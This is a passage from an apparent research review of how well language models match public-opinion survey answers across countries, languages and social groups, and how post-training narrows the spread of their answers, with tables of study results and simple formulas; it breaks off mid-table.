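Rystrøm and colleagues propose a capability threshold to explain why language skill seemed to help Gemma more than the OpenAI models. Below the threshold, they suggest, a model that gets better at a language also follows the instructions better and learns more about the culture, so agreement rises. Above it, other influences dominate, such as the preferences of developers and of the people who rate answers in post-training.

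Some details fit this explanation. Gemma's smallest model had weak language skills, and the OpenAI models began roughly where the larger Gemma models ended. OLMo's slopes were steep in Danish and Dutch but flat in English, the language in which it should be strongest. The preprint also breaks down Gemma's agreement by country, without correcting for self-consistency. In Portuguese, agreement rose with each increase in size. In English, it stagnated or fell from 9B to 27B for most countries. At 9B, Gemma scored 62% on the English tests but only 53% on the Portuguese ones. A threshold of around 60% would produce this pattern, although the tests in the two languages are not equally hard.

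A threshold explains other details less well. OLMo's slope was also flat in Portuguese, and there is no obvious reason why its Portuguese would be past the threshold when its Danish and Dutch are not. A threshold alone also predicts a flat slope for strong models, but the OpenAI slopes in English and Portuguese were clearly negative. Post-training could explain that, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that some difference between them could be used to explain almost any result.

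The preprint suggests testing the idea on the Qwen2.5 family, which has models of many sizes. A proper test would need skill and agreement scores for many models in the same languages, including several well above the supposed threshold.

### Prompts in the local language

A prompt in Arabic is a cue that the user may be Egyptian. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) broadly tests such cues on ten models that were popular in November 2024, when the experiments began, or soon after. They range from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers gave each model 39 WVS items and the 24 items of Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages, each paired with one country. They repeated every prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 responses.

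In an initial test with the bare question, the models switched between answering as a person and as a machine. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI needs no leisure. The main comparison therefore uses prompts that ask for the perspective of a human, or of a person from the country.

For each question, the researchers correlated the 11 countries' average answers with the model's 11 average answers. This measures whether the model's answers differ between countries in the way people's do, so matching people in general earns nothing. The averages over the ten models were:

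| Prompt | 23 WVS questions | 6 Hofstede dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answer as a human | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Local language, answer as a person from the country | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| English, answer as a person from the country | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The model's answers matched people's answers best when English prompts named the country. Naming the country in the local language instead made the match worse. Changing only the language made answers vary between countries almost as much as naming the country in English did. The standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.16 when only the language changed and 0.18 when English prompts named the country, compared with 0.21 among people. But much of the variation caused by language had little to do with how the countries really differ.

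Some of the difference between a model's answers in different languages may come from translation. In the German questionnaire, for instance, "having casual sex" is translated as a phrase meaning sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. German respondents read the same wording, so this is not an error in the comparison, but it can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to what the model knows about Germany.

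The next table shows whether the models' answers are closer to those of the target country or to those of Germany. It gives their correlation with each country's answers over all the WVS questions.

| Target | Local language only: target | Local language only: Germany | Country named in English: target | Country named in English: Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
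| Iran | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

When the models answered in Arabic, their answers resembled Germany's far more than Egypt's. Naming Egypt in an English prompt made their answers resemble Egypt's more than Germany's, but naming China had little effect and naming India had none. The models, including the Chinese ones, generally gave answers closest to those of Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan.

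Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, reached a similar result with one model, GPT-4o mini, and many more countries. They asked the model 13 questions about whether acts such as tax evasion, abortion or political violence are justifiable, repeating each question ten times in every language survey interviewers had used. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each.

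The model's answers varied considerably by language, but the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world was smaller in its answers than in the surveys. Most of the narrowing came from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers stayed near the typical Western range in every language. The model condemned bribery and tax evasion almost everywhere. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers about it varied more between countries than theirs did.

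Some of the loss of variation between countries comes from the method. Vicario and colleagues scored each language once, so every country where all the interviews were in Spanish, from Argentina to Mexico, has the same model answers. These countries can't be distinguished by language alone, whatever the model. But shared languages can't explain why the answers on abortion barely vary between Arabic, Hindi and German. The eleven-language study also found little variation in larger models. On abortion, the variation between countries was 0.45 among people and 0.07 in the models' answers when only the language changed. On homosexuality, the figures were 0.59 and 0.10.

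Liu and colleagues are more positive about prompting in local languages, and their measure probably explains much of the difference. It compares full response distributions, so a prompt in Chinese can raise a model's agreement with China by making its answers more like those of people in general. Their sample also covers ten countries and eight major languages, such as Spanish, Japanese and Russian, but none of the Arabic-, Hindi- or Farsi-speaking countries where language cues worked poorly.

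### Language cues in larger models

If larger models know more languages well, a prompt in the local language might help them more. The scores from Liu and colleagues make it possible to calculate how much agreement changed when the prompt switched from English to Chinese or German:

| Model | China, no country named | China, country named | Germany, no country named | Germany, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
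| Aya-23-35B | +0.007 | +0.006 | +0.027 | +0.040 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.007 | +0.011 | +0.005 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.017 | +0.031 | +0.027 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.052 | +0.045 | +0.041 | +0.017 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.032 | +0.020 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.016 | +0.024 | +0.015 | +0.006 |
| GPT-4 | +0.037 | +0.047 | +0.030 | +0.020 |
| GPT-5 | +0.025 | +0.003 | −0.003 | 0.000 |

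GPT-4 gained more from the local language than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and DeepSeek-V3 gained far more than Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model. But these models also differ in training text and post-training, so the larger gains may not come from size.

GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the local language once the prompt named the country, because it already scored 0.895 for China and 0.913 for Germany in English. In a similar case from the eleven-language study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku at using a country's name, but no better at inferring the country from the language. With only the local language as a cue, both models had an average correlation of 0.27 on the WVS questions. When English prompts named the country, Haiku reached 0.42 and Sonnet 0.52.

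## Countries and communities with little text online

Language models learn from far more text about Canada than about Myanmar. A population is under-represented if it produces, or appears in, little of a model's training text. Models might agree less with such a population's survey answers than with those of other populations. This agreement might also rise more slowly as models grow, or stop rising. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because agreement with a country can start low and catch up, or rise slowly without levelling off.

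Models match some of these populations poorly, partly because little of their text is online. Agreement may rise more slowly with model size for these populations than for others, but the evidence comes from very few countries. No study has yet shown that agreement has permanently stopped rising.

### Where agreement is lowest

In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the default answers of all eight models had low agreement with Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt, and agreement with Iraq was also consistently low. Every model had high agreement with the United States, Canada, Chile, Thailand, Mongolia and Slovakia.

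How unusual a country's opinions are explains this list better than the amount of text online does. The amount of text explains it poorly, since there is far more in Arabic than in Mongolian. Bangladesh and Myanmar have low agreement with most other countries in the survey. Egypt, Libya and Jordan resemble one another but differ from the countries that models match best. One set of default answers can hardly be close to all of these populations, whatever text the model was trained on. Unusual opinions are not the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-R1 fell short of the average-country baseline for most countries. Liu and colleagues single out Myanmar, Egypt and Libya as examples.

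Answers to prompts that name a country are a better test of what a model has learned about that place. Liu and colleagues collected such answers for ten countries, choosing only countries surveyed in a single language that the models support. With English prompts, average agreement across the eight models was lowest for Vietnam, at 0.815, followed by China at 0.836, and was at least 0.853 for each of the others. But Vietnam is not an extreme case, and the ten countries don't include Myanmar, Libya or Bangladesh, so the results are little evidence of how well models predict the populations they match worst by default.

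Sukiennik and colleagues compared the deviation ratios of their 20 countries with the share of web content in each country's main language and with each country's gross domestic product (GDP). They report very strong correlations with both. But the United States is far ahead of every other country on both web content and the deviation ratio, so it probably accounts for much of the correlation with web content.

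Among the other 19 countries, the ratios match the amount of text online in each country's language less closely. India (1.02) and the Philippines (0.98) scored above France (0.96) and Russia (0.77), although French and Russian have many more websites than Hindi or Tagalog. Portugal scored 0.62, the second-lowest ratio, even though Portuguese is a major language online. Language share is also a poor measure of how much text there is about a country, because many Indians and Filipinos write in English, and most Portuguese text comes from Brazil. Rich countries also tend to produce more text, so these correlations cannot separate the effect of text from other effects of wealth.

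### How fast agreement rises

The scores from Liu and colleagues also show how much agreement improved over three generations of OpenAI models. The table covers eight of the ten countries and gives scores for English prompts that name the country.

| Country | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 0.11 |
| Germany | 0.819 | 0.874 | 0.913 | 0.09 |
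| Argentina | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.910 | 0.09 |
| Japan | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.08 |
| Chile | 0.849 | 0.909 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| Brazil | 0.842 | 0.886 | 0.898 | 0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.826 | 0.872 | 0.881 | 0.06 |
| Vietnam | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.834 | 0.04 |

Vietnam scored slightly higher than China with GPT-3.5 Turbo but 0.06 lower with GPT-5. Between those two models, the distance from a perfect score halved for China but shrank by less than a fifth for Vietnam. The amount of text could plausibly explain the difference, since there is much more text in Chinese than in Vietnamese and both countries are one-party states in the same part of the world. But one country is not enough to establish a trend, and Brazil and South Korea also gained much less than China, though neither is short of text.

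Ziems and colleagues found that, across their 35 open base models, general ability explained only 8% of the variance in error for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan, compared with 60% for Canada. To see whether training text could account for this, they counted how often the names of each country's ten largest cities appeared in a random sample of one billion tokens from DCLM, the web corpus used in their controlled experiment. They left out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, a city in both India and Pakistan. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Chinese cities 15,235 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and Myanmar's cities 761 times. The models' error followed general ability more closely for countries whose cities appeared more often, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

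Counts of city names are a rough measure of what a model can learn about opinion. Libya's cities appeared slightly more often than South Korea's, but many mentions of Benghazi or Tripoli probably come from foreign news reports, which contain little information about how Libyans would answer a survey. The correlation is also imprecise. If it was calculated from the eight countries whose counts Ziems and colleagues list, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96.

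### Why a weak correlation is not a flat slope

It is tempting to read the figures of 6% and 8% as a sign that better models hardly improve on Pakistan and Myanmar. But the variance explained measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. For a straight-line fit,

r² = (b × s)² / [(b × s)² + e²],

where b is the slope, s is the standard deviation of general ability across the models, and e is the standard deviation of the models' errors around the line. Suppose that in two countries the survey error falls by 0.10 for each standard deviation of general ability. If the scatter around the line is 0.08 in one country and 0.34 in the other, general ability explains 61% of the variance in the first and 8% in the second. The average improvement is the same in both.

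One would expect more scatter for Myanmar because the 35 models belong to seven families, whose training texts may contain very different amounts about the country. Two equally capable models could differ widely in what they have learned about it. The 85 models in the controlled experiment all learned from the same corpus, which removes this source of scatter. In that experiment, Myanmar's error fell steadily as training compute grew, with a slope of −0.25, and compute explained 90% of the variance. The error also fell in the other 16 countries and territories.

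On the logarithmic scale of a scaling law, a slope of −0.25 means that ten times the compute cuts the error by 44%. When Ziems and colleagues extrapolate to larger models, they instead treat the slope as a fall of 0.25 in the KL divergence itself. The improvement is large on both readings.

They nevertheless conclude that models improve more slowly at matching under-represented opinions, because the error for populations such as those of Pakistan and Myanmar also fell least as general ability rose. Models also matched Myanmar less closely than India, with the lowest average KL divergence among the 35 models at 0.48 for Myanmar and 0.23 for India. The comparison between model families therefore suggests slow improvement, but the controlled experiment shows that the match to a country with very little text can still improve a great deal when the training corpus stays the same.

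Whether Myanmar catches up depends on how its slope compares with those of other countries. If the errors of two countries A and B both follow scaling laws, their ratio is

L_A / L_B = k × C^(β_A − β_B),

where C is the training compute, β_A and β_B are the two slopes, and k is a constant. Suppose Myanmar's error is twice Canada's and both slopes are −0.25. Ten times the compute then cuts both errors by 44%. The absolute gap shrinks, but Myanmar's error is still twice Canada's. If Canada's slope were −0.35 instead, Myanmar's error would rise from 2 to about 2.5 times Canada's, even though both countries had improved.

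Held and colleagues introduced the term "relative scaling law" for a formula that tracks gaps like this. In their experiment on regional varieties of written English, the gaps between varieties changed as training compute grew, and whether they widened or narrowed depended on population size. Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for survey answers. The country-level results from Ziems and colleagues are the obvious data to use for it.

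### Signs of a plateau in Vietnam

Liu and colleagues tried several prompts, so the scores for Vietnam allow a rough check on whether agreement has stopped rising. Some prompts included local examples, the real Vietnamese response distributions for five other survey questions.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| English, Vietnam named | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.834 |
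| English, Vietnam named, local examples | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam named | 0.811 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam named, local examples | 0.841 | 0.881 | 0.871 |

For Vietnam, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 with only one of the five prompts. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because the two models' scores differ by at most 0.01, which is too small to interpret, and GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort. With the most informative prompt, scores for the other seven countries also improved very little between GPT-4 and GPT-5, by 0.003 to 0.012, so the slowdown with that prompt is not specific to Vietnam, although the other countries levelled off at around 0.90 or higher.

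Switching the prompt from English to Vietnamese and adding local examples raised GPT-5's score from 0.834 to 0.871, about as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 with the simpler English prompt. The switch to Vietnamese alone raised the score by 0.02. Unlike the examples, it gave the model no new facts about Vietnamese opinion, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about that opinion that it did not use when answering in English. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-5, reaching 0.885 with the most informative prompt.

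### Countries far from English-speaking norms

Wedgwood and colleagues found in July 2026 that naming the country in the prompt tended to help less for Britain and the United States than for other countries. If a shortage of text were the main obstacle, one might expect the opposite. The table shows how much closer each model came to the surveyed population when it predicted how a person from the country would answer, compared with its default answers in English. It also includes three models built for a particular language.

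| Model | Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Jais-2-8B-Chat (Arabic) | −0.022 | – | – |
| Airavata (Hindi) | – | 0.031 | – |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B (Russian) | – | – | 0.010 |

Jordan had the largest gain of all 13 groups in three of the four general models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Great Britain, 0.018 for French-speaking Canadians and 0.025 for the United States. For these three groups, Qwen's predictions were further from the survey than its default answers.

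Part of this pattern follows from the measure. A model's default answers may already be close to American opinion but very far from Jordanian opinion, which leaves little room to improve for the United States and much more for Jordan. A large gain for Jordan also doesn't mean that the final predictions are more accurate for Jordan than for the United States. The results do show that these models have learned useful facts about several populations whose opinions their default answers match badly.

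Those facts seem rather general. GPT-5.4 gained most on questions about religion and science, and it correctly placed the Arab countries well above the world average in religiosity and China, Canada and Britain well below it. It did much worse on trust in institutions, predicting far more trust than Indians report and missing the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. Well-known contrasts between countries probably appear in a lot of text, including text by foreigners, while facts about how much people trust their courts or elections are harder to find.

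The results are reassuring mainly for large populations, because Wedgwood and colleagues chose widely spoken languages and countries with many WVS respondents. Their 13 groups include Egypt and India but not Myanmar or Libya. Even a country very different from Britain can appear in plenty of text.

The three specialised models did no better on their home populations than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Airavata came close to Claude on India, but Jais moved away from Arab opinion. Focusing on the local language does not seem to have made up for other weaknesses. But two of the three models have only 8 billion parameters, so this comparison cannot show what more Arabic or Russian text would do for a large model.

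### Groups within countries

A national average can hide large differences between groups, such as religious and secular people. Hu and colleagues tested whether models can predict the answers of these narrower groups. Using the same survey questions, they compared models' SimBench scores for predicting the whole population's answers with their scores for predicting the answers of people who share a particular trait. The table gives the average change in score across five leading models.

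| Trait named in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religiosity or religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.2 |
| Employment status | −3.0 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Marital status | −1.8 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The losses are largest for religion and politics, where people's traits are closely tied to their opinions. Hu and colleagues regard the figures as an upper limit because the test favours questions on which groups differ. Models with higher overall scores did not have smaller losses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on SimBench, lost 3.1 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.3. This comparison does not test the effect of model size, because the five models come from three developers and are all fairly strong.

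*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports a more recent and more encouraging result. It tested whether models could tell in which direction a group's answers differ from a reference distribution. Imam, who works at the Norwegian company Bineric AI, trained a model on European survey data. That model was right 84% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did about as well. A statistical model that used only demographic data was right 77% of the time. But a model can get the direction right and still greatly misjudge the size of a difference.

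These tests concern groups that the prompt describes. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined default answers instead. They used the latest available round of the European Social Survey, for which interviewers questioned 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek answered the survey's questions on values and opinions 20 times each, in English. For each question, Wightman and colleagues took the model's most frequent answer and computed how close it was to each respondent's:

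agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

The next table shows the differences between groups, averaged over the questions that all ten models answered. In each row, the models' answers agreed more with those of the group named first.

| Groups compared | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
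| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |
| People with a Western and a non-Western immigrant background | 0.007 |

Agreement was also higher with more educated people and those in white-collar jobs. These differences are substantial, given that the models' average agreement with the whole sample ranged only from 0.58 to 0.75.

A shortage of text cannot easily explain all of the gaps. The models' answers agreed more with those of people who live on farms or in the countryside than with those of people in cities. Agreement was also above average at both extremes of internet use, although people who spend little or no time online are unlikely to have written much of the training text. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the lower agreement with religious people may come from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which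 most models either declined to answer or supported equal rights. If so, more text by religious people would not necessarily close the gap, because the models' answers may reflect what developers want an assistant to say.

Differences in population make-up do not explain the gaps between countries either. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of age, education, income, religion and other traits. The standard deviation between countries fell only from 0.032 to 0.029 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it changed little for the other models. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variance in individual agreement, at least as much as all 15 social traits together. Country and traits combined explained considerably more, up to 43% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model can therefore match a country fairly well on average and still be much closer to some of its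 people than to others.

How much country matters depends on the questions. For most models, country explained much less on 21 items about basic personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or success, than on the full set, which also covers political and social issues.

The study also offers limited evidence on newer models, with no sign of a general rise in agreement across recent generations. Average agreement was 0.591 for GPT-5.2 and 0.581 for GPT-5.5, and about 0.61 for both DeepSeek V3 and V4. Claude improved from 0.703 with Opus 4.6 to 0.745 with Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 often chose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

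### Ethnic, religious and Indigenous minorities

There is much less evidence on minorities. In the European data, Muslims had the lowest agreement of any social group, 0.035 below the average for the whole sample. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.01 below it. Pooling 30 countries gives enough respondents for these estimates, but it treats Muslims in Bulgaria, Sweden and Israel as one group.

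*Mind the Gap* (2026) measured how well models' answers represent public opinion in Asia and reports lower scores on questions that mention religion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 90% on these questions and 94.6% on others, and GPT-4o mini's scores were almost the same. Prompts in the local language brought all three models tested closer to people's answers, as they did for most models in Vietnam. However, a lower score on questions about religion doesn't necessarily mean a lower score for members of religious minorities.

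*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines race in American data from the Pew Research Center. The researchers replaced the entire demographic description in the prompt and measured how much one model's predictions changed. With ordinary prompts, the predictions changed by less than 2% of the model's error and did not reliably move closer to the new group's answers. Racial descriptions had the weakest effect and were the most sensitive to wording. The model was therefore giving nearly the same answer for everyone, so a reasonable average score for a minority would not have shown that it had learned anything about that minority.

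SimBench's breakdown of results by trait does not include ethnicity, and no published study appears to compare language models with the survey answers of Indigenous peoples. One reason is that surveys include few people from small groups. In a national sample of 1,200 people, a minority that makes up 2% of the population supplies about 24 respondents, fewer than the 30 that Ziems and colleagues required for a group. Samples are even smaller for combinations of traits, such as older women from a minority, so Hu and colleagues left them out. WVS teams also need not translate the questionnaire for small linguistic minorities, which reduces coverage further.

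Small samples also limit how well any model can score. The noise floor is the error that would remain for a perfect model because the survey reached only some of the population. If half of a group agrees with a statement, the average gap between the true share and the share in a random sample of n people is about

0.8 × √(0.25 / n).

Sampling noise on a typical question is 1.2 percentage points for 1,200 respondents, but 8 points for 24 respondents from a minority. A model that knew the minority's opinions exactly would still appear to be wrong by 8 points. Measured agreement with a small group would therefore level off sooner than agreement with a whole country, even if models kept learning about both at the same rate. Interviewing 400 members of the minority would reduce the noise to 2 points.

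## How post-training narrows the spread of answers

People disagree on most survey questions, but an assistant often gives the same answer every time. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of various people and had it answer American opinion questions as each of them, 50 times per question. In 57% of person-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same. Base models usually vary their answers more, so post-training probably causes much of this repetition. This repetition can lower a model's agreement with a divided population even if the model has learned how that population divides.

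### Why preferred answers crowd out the rest

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score replies as those people would, and training then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the best solution when there are two possible replies:

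π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(1/β),

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer reply y. Suppose the model starts out evenly divided and 60% of raters prefer reply A. If β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. With no penalty at all, a majority of 51% is enough to eliminate the other reply, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. This makes sense for an assistant. Always giving A satisfies 60% of raters, while giving A 60% of the time satisfies only 52%.

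Post-training can narrow the spread of answers even without RLHF. Jang and colleagues found that the post-trained version of Mistral 7B v0.3 was also much worse than the base version at varying its answers, although it reportedly had only supervised training on example replies. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that post-training may focus too heavily on tasks with a single correct answer.

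Whether this narrowing worsens the match with people's answers depends on how divided people are. The table gives two invented four-option questions. Cubing the base model's shares and rescaling them to total 100% imitates post-training. The error is the total variation distance between the model's shares and people's.

| Question | People | Base model | Post-trained model | Base error | Post-trained error |
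|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 90/6/3/1 | 60/20/12/8 | 95/4/1/0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Divided | 35/30/20/15 | 40/30/20/10 | 64/27/8/1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The base model's most likely answer to the consensus question is also the most common survey answer, but the model gives it too little probability, so narrowing the spread removes most of the error. On the divided question, the base model's spread of answers is already close to the survey's, and narrowing it makes the error about six times as large.

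### Consensus and divided questions in SimBench

Hu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) models. They measured how divided people are on a question by normalised entropy,

H = −Σ P(k) × log P(k) / log n,

where P(k) is the share of people who choose option k and n is the number of options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people are evenly divided. The invented questions have values of 0.30 and 0.96. Americans' answers about the importance of religion come to 0.99, and Egyptians' answers about the importance of God to less than 0.1.

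Instruction tuning helped less on questions where people's answers were more spread out, as measured by entropy. It raised SimBench scores by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement, made no difference at an entropy of about 0.8, and lowered scores above that. The decline was almost linear, with a correlation of −0.94, but this correlation is so high partly because it uses averages over groups of questions. In a regression on individual questions, the relationship with entropy had the same direction, but entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variance in error.

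Base models may match surveys well on questions that divide people without containing much information about people's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these models' answers can be close to uniform, which is nearly right when people are evenly divided. Some of the drop in match after instruction tuning may therefore come from answers becoming less uniform rather than from lost information.

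Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the harm done by narrower answers from the other effects of instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of the models' predictions by 0.11, and an increase of 1 in entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher. Multiplying the two unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points. The remaining effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction following and better use of the group description, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

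These figures depend on how the models gave their answers, since only the tuned models stated percentages. When Hu and colleagues read option probabilities from tuned models too, the scores were far lower, often below zero. The gain of 6.46 points therefore comes partly from stating percentages, a method that suits assistants, and the loss of 1.74 points probably understates how much tuning narrows a model's direct answers.

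Tuned models outperform base models mainly above about 10 billion parameters, starting at 14B in Qwen2.5 but only at 32B in OLMo 2. Larger models thus seem to benefit more from post-training, at least when they write out percentages.

### The stages of post-training

Developers usually post-train a model in several stages. Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into Tulu 3, an open assistant. At each stage, the model predicted WVS respondents' answers from descriptions of them, and Ziaei divided the standard deviation of its predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers. The comparison covers five Western countries (Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others, including Nigeria, China and Brazil.

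| Version | Correct answers | Spread ratio, Western countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised training | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised training removed about half of the overall spread and opened a large gap between Western and other countries, while accuracy hardly changed. The later stages restored very little.

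Ziaei took only the model's most probable answer for each person, so a ratio below 1 is not necessarily a fault. She estimates that even the best possible single guesses would keep only about 0.31 of the spread, because a short description cannot determine someone's answer. But the Wasserstein distance from the real distributions also rose after supervised training, from 0.52 to 0.71. The test covers only six questions. The gap between Western and other countries was very small in Qwen 3.5 9B, so post-training doesn't always produce such a gap.

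On one of the six questions, GPT-4o predicted that every respondent would say it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Most people do give that answer, but the average among Kenyans was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10. A developer may well want an assistant to take this position by default, but the task here was to predict other people's answers.

Jang and colleagues found that models' answers moved further from requested proportions over several stages of post-training. They told models to produce set proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and compared 200 answers with the target. In OLMo 2, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised training, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

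Two further experiments link the narrowing to post-training rather than to extra training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much more training on code and other text but no instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17, against 0.20 for the original base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one. Jang and colleagues also took the change that supervised training made to OLMo 2's parameters and added different amounts of it to the base model. The error grew with the amount added, from 0.24 with none of the change to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 1.25 times the change. This is good evidence that post-training causes the narrowing, although the models in these comparisons are small and the targets artificial.

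Models seem to retain information about the spread of people's answers after post-training. When GPT-4o answered as 100 described people in turn, the pooled answers were 0.46 away from the results of American surveys. When it estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. The estimates were closer than the pooled answers even on the 25 questions where the estimates were worst. Wedgwood and colleagues similarly found that prediction did better than role-play in all 13 groups for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 11 for Qwen3-235B, but in only seven for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

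A model can give narrower answers within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared six groups of Americans, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. When base models answered as members of these groups, the differences between groups were about 70% as large as in reality. With post-trained models, they were about twice as large as in reality, which suggests stereotyping.

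### Higher agreement with less diversity

Further training on survey answers can also remove differences between countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested six assistants with 4 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They gave each model descriptions of 80 respondents from each of 14 countries and had it answer 31 WVS questions as each respondent. They then trained each model on answers from 20 other respondents per country and repeated the test. They also trained a second version without the American and Australian data.

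The agreement score gives full credit for a respondent's exact answer and, on ordered questions, partial credit for a nearby one. Diversity uses the same formula to measure how much the answers differ between respondents from different countries. Across the models and both training sets, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
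| Share of answers that match the most common human answer | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |
| Different options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

Agreement rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But after training, most models gave the same answer to a question for almost everyone. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the models always chose "do not trust very much", although 54% of people chose "trust somewhat".

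The agreement score rewards a narrower spread of answers. When a description leaves someone's answer uncertain, the best guess is the most common answer, or the middle one on an ordered question. A model can therefore score higher by dropping variation it cannot predict. But this does not benefit every group. For the Nigerian group that each model matched worst, agreement fell in all six models when the training data left out Americans and Australians. With the full data, it rose in three models and fell in three.

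These models had already been trained as assistants, so the study shows the effect of further training on survey data, not of ordinary post-training. As in Ziaei's results, accuracy and spread can move in opposite directions.

### Why averages can improve while distributions get worse

Kim and Baek found that the chat versions of Yi and Llama 2 agreed with people better than the base versions did. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they correlated average answers, which doesn't measure how much people disagree on each question.

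Suppose a survey asks four yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage who answer yes.

| Question | People | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 45% | 0% |

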